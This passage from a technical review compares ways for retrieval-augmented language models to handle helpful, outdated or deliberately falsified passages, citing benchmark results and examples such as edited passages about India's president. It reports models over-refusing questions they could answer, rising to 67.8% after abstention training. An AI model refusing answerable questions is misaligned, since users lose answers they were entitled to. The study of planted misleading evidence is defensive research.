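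The analysis also doesn't match the main results. At least 16.0%, 17.8% and 29.8% of Llama's questions counted as uncertain in the analysis, but TARG retrieved for only 0.8%, 0.1% and 10.8% in the main results, supposedly with the same thresholds. If the lower rates are right, the gate skipped nearly all the useful retrieval on TriviaQA, where passages would have helped on 3.2% of questions.

Even without these problems, TARG would not settle what to do with evidence already retrieved, because it computes its score before the search. Uncertain questions include most of those on which retrieval helps Llama and many on which it harms, and a gate has to use the passages to tell the two groups apart. TARG also saves search time, but that no longer matters once the passages have been retrieved.

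Thresholds tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. With Llama, a threshold tuned on Natural Questions gave 68.2% accuracy on TriviaQA, compared with 83.6% after retuning. A system that receives a mixture of questions would have to use one threshold for all of them.

### Confidence against simpler rules

Dong and colleagues tested confidence more fairly. Their score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its closed-book answer. The system keeps that answer when the score is high, and the model reads one or five passages when it is low. They compared this gate with the best rule that ignores the question, such as reading one passage every time or retrieving for a random half of the questions, and held both to the same limit on the average number of passages.

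On TriviaQA with the Wikipedia index, the gate beat the best simple rule by about 5 points for the smaller Qwen3 model when the limit was one, two or three passages per question. For the larger model, it gained only 1.0 point at a limit of three. An oracle that chose between the closed-book answer and the answer with five passages would have beaten the larger model's closed-book score by 9.2 points, so using confidence achieved little of the possible gain.

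The gate gained at most 1.1 points at these limits with the pools that usually contained the answer. Confidence helped rank questions by whether they would benefit from a first passage, but it was little better than chance at ranking them by whether they would benefit from five passages instead of one. Using confidence also takes extra time, since producing the closed-book answer took nearly as long as answering with one passage.

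On multi-hop questions, showing a model more passages only when its confidence was low did worse than having it read all of them. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, asked three models to state their confidence as a number. If the number was 0.7 or higher, the system gave the model's answer. Otherwise, it showed the model the next of three batches of passages, and if the number was still below 0.7 after all three, it gave no answer. A second version applied the threshold after adjusting the stated confidence to match how often answers with that confidence had been right.

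| GPT-OSS-120B, share of all questions answered correctly | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 51.6% | 21.0% |
| Gate with stated confidence | 70.7% | 45.6% |
| Gate with adjusted confidence | 78.7% | 28.9% |
| All three batches | 89.3% | 61.7% |

Every model gave the most correct answers on both datasets when it read all three batches. On MuSiQue, the adjustment raised the share of GPT-OSS-120B's answers that were correct from 49.9% to 80.3%, but the system answered only 36% of the questions.

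The comparison favours reading everything, because Chhikara built the batches from gold passages mixed with distractors, so reading more nearly always helped. A real search may never find the gold passages. But the study explains why good confidence estimates are not enough for a gate. They measure how likely the current answer is to be right, and a model may be unsure about a question that no further passage would help it answer.

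### Signals that take the passages into account

Predictions improve when the model has both the question and the passages. The predictor by Dado and colleagues that reads a model's internal state adds two small trained components to the language model. One processes the question alone, and the other processes the question with five passages. Each predicts the quality of the answer before the model starts writing it. The predicted benefit of retrieval is the logarithm of the ratio of the two predictions.

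The correlation with the actual benefit ranged from 0.35 to 0.61, depending on the model, dataset, search method and quality measure. Without training, scores based only on the search results never had a correlation above 0.31. The predictions improved further in the one setting where the model wrote the first few tokens of both answers, and most of that improvement came by the eighth token.

Better predictions led to only slightly better choices. With Falcon and keyword search, and GPT-4o judging answer quality, the predictor picked the right option on about 62% of Natural Questions, compared with 58.6% for always using retrieval. On HotpotQA the figures were about 68% and 67.1%. Dado and colleagues don't divide the remaining mistakes into false rejections and false acceptances, so it is unclear how much useful evidence the system withheld.

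Another approach is to score the finished answers. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Asked without retrieval what gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel, the model answered "Moonstone", which the probe scored 0.57. With a retrieved passage, the model answered "Diamond", which scored 0.90, and the system returned that answer. But the system does not retrieve anything when the model's first answer scores highly, so a confident but outdated answer can go unchecked.

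Few studies report an AUC for separating helpful passages from harmful ones. The closest figures come from *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), in which models revised their answers after reading other models' messages rather than retrieved passages. A probe separated harmful revisions from beneficial ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, roughly as well as models distinguished their own right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for revising did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.46.

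A gate based on confidence blocked about 95% of the harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too. This is similar to the result of the bell-curve calculation in the theory section, where a gate with an AUC of 0.82 that stops 95% of the bad items keeps only about 36% of the good ones.

Detecting an error is also much easier than predicting its effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers planted errors in traces given to two Llama models as context. Probes detected the errors with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.993, but their AUCs for predicting which errors would turn a right answer into a wrong one were 0.49 and 0.53.

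A detector of that quality could still help a gate, since withholding a false passage that would have done no harm seldom makes the answer worse. *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) reports that classifiers using a model's internal representations removed nearly all the planted misleading passages, and that answers improved. True passages that may not help are harder to handle, because withholding the ones that would have helped loses right answers.

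No score can help if the fallback is almost always wrong. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tests systems that update a model's knowledge by supplying changed facts. On one benchmark, gating lowered accuracy by up to 15.87 points. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because confidence in the wrong facts was already above 0.97. Even an oracle that chose the best action for each query did no better than one fixed rule, because abstaining almost never succeeded. A builder can check for this problem before developing a score by running a sample of questions with and without the evidence and counting how many right answers an oracle would add.

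## Evidence that is relevant but false: cross-checking, abstaining and training instead of withholding

Changing one name in a passage can make it false without making it less relevant. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Setiawan took a genuine passage about the singer Tami Lynn and replaced only her name, with "Anne Archer". The edited passage is still fluent and on topic, and a retriever scores topic rather than accuracy. A test of whether the passage supports the answer would pass it too, because it now supports "Anne Archer".

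To catch the error, a system has to compare the passage with other passages or with the model's internal knowledge, which can be out of date.

### Rejecting a correction

For another of Setiawan's questions, about who the president of India is, the recorded answer is Ram Nath Kovind, who left office in July 2022. The edited passage names Jaime Jarrín, a baseball broadcaster. Suppose a model's training ended in 2021 and a gate withholds any passage that contradicts the model's closed-book answer, "Kovind".

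| Passage | Is it right about the current president? | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kovind took office in July 2017 | No, outdated | Show |
| Jarrín took office in July 2017 | No, false | Withhold |
| Droupadi Murmu took office in July 2022 | Yes | Withhold |

The gate rejects both the passage about Murmu and the one about Jarrín because neither agrees with "Kovind". The check is circular because it relies on the outdated knowledge that retrieval is meant to correct. Requiring the model to be confident doesn't solve the problem, because a model can be confident in an answer that was correct when its training ended. When Setiawan's models gave a closed-book answer, they reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100, so a cut-off of 50 rarely excluded one.

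A benchmark that lists "Kovind" as the correct answer would even mark the gate's answer as right. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) reports a manual check of 1,000 Natural Questions items that found faulty reference answers for 240, about four-fifths of them outdated. Correcting the outdated answers raised one model's score from 71.2% to 75.5%. Tests that use the original answers can therefore make trusting the model's memory look safer than it is.

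Adding ordinary search results corrects a model's wrong answer about as often as it turns a right answer wrong. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *ASTUTE RAG*, put 1,042 questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without ten passages from Google. Exactly one of the two answers was right on 19.2% of the questions. In these cases, the answer without passages was right 47.4% of the time and the answer with passages 52.6%. A gate that always kept the answer without passages in these cases would do slightly worse than no gate.

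Setiawan measured how much the model's own errors weaken such a check, using the version that abstains when a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the check abstained on 30.5% of the questions that the model could answer correctly from the gold passages it had. When Setiawan tested the passages against the correct answer instead of the closed-book one, the rate fell to 1.1%. The share of misleading questions answered barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. So nearly all the rejections of good evidence came from errors in the model's memory, not from the entailment model.

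Using the correct answer helped much less when two of the five passages didn't contain it. The system then wrongly abstained on 58.3% of the questions, compared with 63.9% when it used the closed-book answer. Setiawan suggests that the entailment model may treat an on-topic passage without the answer as a contradiction.

Agreement among independent sources can settle a conflict between a passage and the model's memory. If several news sites separately report that Murmu took office, a system has good reason to overrule the model's remembered answer, "Kovind". Suppose three sites are each wrong about such facts 20% of the time. All three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if two of them copied the third, because the copies add no evidence.

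Counting sources can also favour an outdated answer. Pages written during Kovind's five years in office may outnumber pages about Murmu, and only one page may report a change on the day it happens. A system therefore needs to check when each page appeared and where its information came from, as well as how many pages agree.

### Astute RAG: grouping the evidence by what it supports

Astute RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, treats the model's memory as one more source. It works as follows:

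1. The model writes a passage that answers the question from memory, or states that it doesn't know.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as coming from memory or from search.
3. The model groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and leaves out irrelevant information.
4. For each group, it proposes an answer and states its confidence, based on how credible the sources are and how well they agree.
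5. It chooses the best-supported answer.

A single prompt covers the last three steps, so the method needs only two calls to the model and no training.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage the model wrote from memory wrongly named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage fell into the same group. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and answered correctly. Another question was who won the Oscar for best actor when *Titanic* was nominated. The model gave no answer with the retrieved passages alone. After finding one retrieved passage that agreed with the model's memory, Astute RAG correctly answered Jack Nicholson.

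The table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in percent. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions. Self-Route is the closest comparison to a withholding gate because it switches between answering with the passages and answering closed-book.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | PopQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 47.1 | 82.0 | 50.4 | 29.8 | 54.5 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 44.4 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 55.5 |
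| Self-Route | 47.5 | 78.8 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 58.1 |
| Astute RAG | 52.2 | 84.1 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 |

When exactly one of the closed-book and retrieval answers was right, Astute RAG gave the right one about 80% of the time. An oracle that always chose the right one would score about 64.6% overall, and Astute RAG achieved roughly two-thirds of the oracle's gain over ordinary retrieval. It also correctly answered some questions that the model got wrong both with and without retrieval. Its lead over Self-Route was 3.6 points with Claude and 3.7 with Mistral-Large, but 1.6 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and only 0.1 with the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo.

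Removing irrelevant passages accounted for little of the improvement. With Gemini, filtering the retrieved passages raised the score from 53.7% with ordinary retrieval to 54.8%. Filtering them together with a passage from the model's memory raised it to 57.9%, and the full method scored 59.2%.

We can learn little about false evidence from these tests. In the worst case Wang and colleagues tried, all five passages were unhelpful, but none contained a planted false answer. Ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 points below the closed-book answers there, while Astute RAG nearly matched them.

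### BRIDGE: memory, passages or refusal

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, did plant false answers. Their system, BRIDGE, can also refuse when neither source seems reliable. It starts with a retrieved passage and a statement of what the model already knows, and then does the following:

1. A small language model reads the question and divides 100% between a weight for retrieval, *a*, and a weight for memory, *b*. A question about the iPhone 16 should get a high *a* if the phone came out after the model's training ended.
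2. The answering model writes several narrower questions. The system sends some to the search engine and some to the model itself, in proportion to the weights.
3. A scorer measures how similar the texts are. *R* is the similarity between the original passage and the newly retrieved text, and *M* is the similarity between the original statement from memory and the model's new answers.
4. If the retrieved text and the text from memory are similar enough, the system uses both. Otherwise, it calculates a trust score for each source:

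retrieval trust = a × [R + (1 − M)]

memory trust = b × [M + (1 − R)]

5. If memory has the higher score, the system uses memory if that score is above 0.5 and refuses otherwise. If retrieval scores at least as high as memory, the system uses the passages at 1.1 or more and refuses below 0.5. In between, it rewrites the narrower questions and tries again, refusing after three failures.

For example, if *a* is 0.8, *R* is 0.9 and *M* is 0.4, retrieval trust is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and memory trust is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The system then answers from the passages.

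Dai and colleagues built a multiple-choice dataset with four situations and gave every model the same text to represent its memory. The table shows BRIDGE's accuracy in percent.

| Situation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage both right | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| Memory right, passage false | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Memory outdated or missing, passage right | 75.4 | 90.9 |
| Memory outdated or missing, passage false (refusing is correct) | 50.8 | 61.6 |

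The near-perfect scores with false passages are partly due to the dataset. The supplied memory was wrong or missing only for facts that were new or had changed since February 2023. BRIDGE could therefore do well by recognising questions about recent facts, without checking whether a passage was true. The dataset has no cases where a passage corrects the model about an old fact.

The rules in the last two steps mainly helped BRIDGE refuse to answer. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same texts and similarity scores without those rules, it got 96.2% right when its memory was right and the passage was false, but it refused correctly only 7.9% of the time. Even with the rules, BRIDGE failed to refuse in many cases where it should have, possibly because it scores similarity rather than agreement. Two passages that differ only in naming the A17 or the A18 as the iPhone 16's chip are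 almost identical, even though they contradict each other.

The researchers also used three other datasets. The table gives exact-match scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two of them. One contains news questions with true evidence, and the other contains HotpotQA questions with planted false passages.

| Method | Recent news, true evidence | Planted false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 72.5 | 44.4 |
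| OPIN, which favours the passages | 76.3 | 23.5 |
| USC, which favours the model's most consistent answer | 26.3 | 70.7 |
| Astute RAG | 74.0 | 43.4 |
| BRIDGE | 78.5 | 72.2 |

OPIN and USC show the drawback of always favouring one source. Astute RAG did not protect this model against the planted passages, although it beat ordinary retrieval by 4.7 points with Qwen 72B. Dai and colleagues did not include a simple gate that falls back on closed-book answering.

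### MIRAGE: checking claims against other sources

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on questions that need long answers, such as biographies. Its system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim. An entailment model compares claims from different passages and marks them as supporting or contradicting each other. The system also searches for evidence against the leading claims. It then scores each claim, mainly by how many others support it, and removes claims that conflict with the rest.

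The remaining claims pass the gate if few of them contradict each other and they come from enough different websites. The model then writes its answer from those claims alone. If they fail, the system withholds everything and the model answers closed-book.

To create false evidence, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit passages while keeping them fluent and on topic. Each edit changed a date or name, reversed a claim, left out an important condition or invented details such as a committee. The gate accepted the evidence for 87.2% of questions when all the passages were genuine, 48.6% when half had errors and none when all did. It therefore wrongly rejected entirely genuine evidence for 12.8% of questions. That rate fell to 0.1% with the best settings the researchers found for the same entailment model, so it depends heavily on the gate's settings.

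The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average scores on four datasets. The scores measure how many well-supported facts an answer contains. The entailment gate comes from Yoran and colleagues.

| System | Half the passages edited | All passages edited |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| Entailment gate | 64.8 | 59.1 |
| BRIDGE | 67.9 | 60.8 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
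| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

Only MIRAGE beat the closed-book answers. When every passage was false, its gate withheld the evidence for every question, so its 2.1-point lead over closed-book must come from something other than the evidence. The fall-back prompt is a likely cause, because it includes instructions to avoid speculation and be explicit about uncertainty. When half the passages were genuine, MIRAGE gained 7.5 points over closed-book, which suggests that it kept useful claims while removing false ones.

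With entirely genuine passages, MIRAGE scored 87.6 and ordinary retrieval 85.3, but the false rejections may still have made some answers worse. The score for each dataset is the median over its questions, and worse answers to about one question in eight would hardly change it.

The test also favoured cross-checking, because GPT-4o-mini edited each passage separately, and errors made this way will often contradict each other. If one website copied a rumour from another, their passages would agree, and the gate would count each website as a separate source. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy.

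### Asking the model to abstain

A system that can't tell which source is right could decline to answer. Setiawan tested this with Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages under several conditions:

- All five were gold passages, with repeats where a question had fewer than five.
- Three were gold and two were on topic but didn't contain the answer.
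- None were gold, and none contained the answer.
- One was a gold passage with the answer changed, and the other four didn't contain the answer.

Because the questions stayed the same, any change in behaviour came from the passages. Setiawan could make a suitable false passage for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

The study compared three prompts and two checks. The first prompt was an instruction to use only the passages, the second added an instruction to abstain if they didn't contain enough information, and the third added an instruction to reason first about whether they did. The two checks were described earlier: one compares the closed-book answer with the answer based on the passages, and the other compares it with the passages themselves. The table gives averages in percent.

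| Prompt or check | Answered with a false passage | Answered with gold passages | Wrongly abstained with gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| Reason first, then decide | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Check for contradiction | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly under the second prompt, so that prompt scores zero by definition. The second prompt also removed some correct answers. Of the 378 answers that only the first prompt produced from gold passages, 46% were right.

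Across all prompts and checks, the models answered in 2,350 of 7,980 attempts with a false passage. They repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of these replies, gave another wrong answer in 36.2% and gave the correct answer in 4.3%. These figures include the prompt that never mentioned abstaining, so they aren't limited to cases where the models had permission to decline.

Reasoning first made little difference because the model was prompted to check only whether a passage contained enough information to answer, and a false passage does.

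None of the five options fell back on the closed-book answer. Doing so would have recovered few correct answers for these small models, which got only 12.0% of the 532 questions right closed-book. But they answered correctly in only about 1.3% of all attempts with a false passage, so withholding the passage could still have helped a little. Larger models would have more to gain because they know more.

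Abstaining does more harm when the model knows the answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B ten irrelevant passages per question. The model refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer alone, up from 0% without passages. Training it to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge raised this refusal rate to 67.8%.

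Zhou and colleagues then compared abstaining with a system that could also answer from the model's memory. Their system measures the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, and uses the difference to choose between answering from memory, answering with the passages and abstaining. When the original Qwen model abstained whenever uncertainty was high, it refused 77.0% of the questions it could answer without passages, compared with 28.2% under the more flexible system. The share of replies that were either right answers or proper refusals rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. All the passages in this comparison were irrelevant, so the system could not lose accuracy by rejecting a passage that corrected the model's memory.

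### Changing how the model uses evidence

Yoran and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a mix of good and bad passages worked better than the entailment gate. This training teaches the model to ignore unhelpful text. Two methods from 2026 make larger changes to how models use evidence.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to remove the conflict by training models that know few facts. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept the same label throughout a document but not across documents, so a model could learn how sentences work without learning much about a particular person. The software that replaced the names missed an estimated 10% to 13% of them, but the models still answered almost no factual questions correctly without evidence. In use, the system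 also replaces the names in the question and passages, then restores them in the answer.

The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size, trained on the same text with the names left in. With passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, against 35.7 for the ordinary version. It also abstained on 19% of questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary version. Its F1 score was higher when the search found the gold passage (89.4 against 86.1) and when it didn't (62.7 against 54.3).

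These comparisons varied whether the evidence was present, not whether it was true, and their baseline was an ordinary model rather than a gate. A model of this kind would presumably accept the passage about Murmu, because it has no outdated belief about Kovind, but it would accept the passage about Jarrín just as readily, because both names become labels. It also has almost no internal knowledge, so a gate that withheld the false passage would leave it unable to answer.

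Such a model might be more useful as a validator. Cohen and colleagues found that it was better than the ordinary version at judging whether a text supports a claim, with an F1 score of 93.9 against 84.1 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. A validator that knows few facts can't easily fill gaps in the evidence from memory, which could make it more reliable at judging support, though not at judging truth.

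*ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of parts of a passage instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. A separate encoder turns each token in the retrieved passages into a vector, and the passages don't appear in the prompt. A small trained component compares each vector with the language model's internal state for the question and gives the token a score between 0 and 1. The system multiplies this score by a learned factor for the token's position to get the vector's weight, then adds up the weighted vectors and puts the result into one of the language model's layers. An unhelpful token can have almost no effect, but the system never removes it completely.

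After training on each dataset, Qwen2.5-14B averaged an F1 of 37.1 with ReFilter across four question sets. It averaged 34.3 with passages in the prompt and 33.3 without retrieval. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, weighting tokens averaged 25.2 and weighting whole passages averaged 24.1. Weighting whole passages did better on HotpotQA, by 23.0 to 20.4, although Chen and colleagues call the advantage of weighting tokens consistent.

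The ReFilter paper tested its method with bad evidence by replacing one-third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with unrelated medical articles. ReFilter's scores fell less than those of the other methods, none of which used a gate to withhold passages. An unrelated medical article is much easier to discount than a passage that gives a false answer to the question. In an example where the correct answer was Iraq, ReFilter gave high weights to the word "Iraq" in the passages. Another country's name in its place would probably have received a high weight too, because the training rewards finding the answer in the text and doesn't test whether the text is true.
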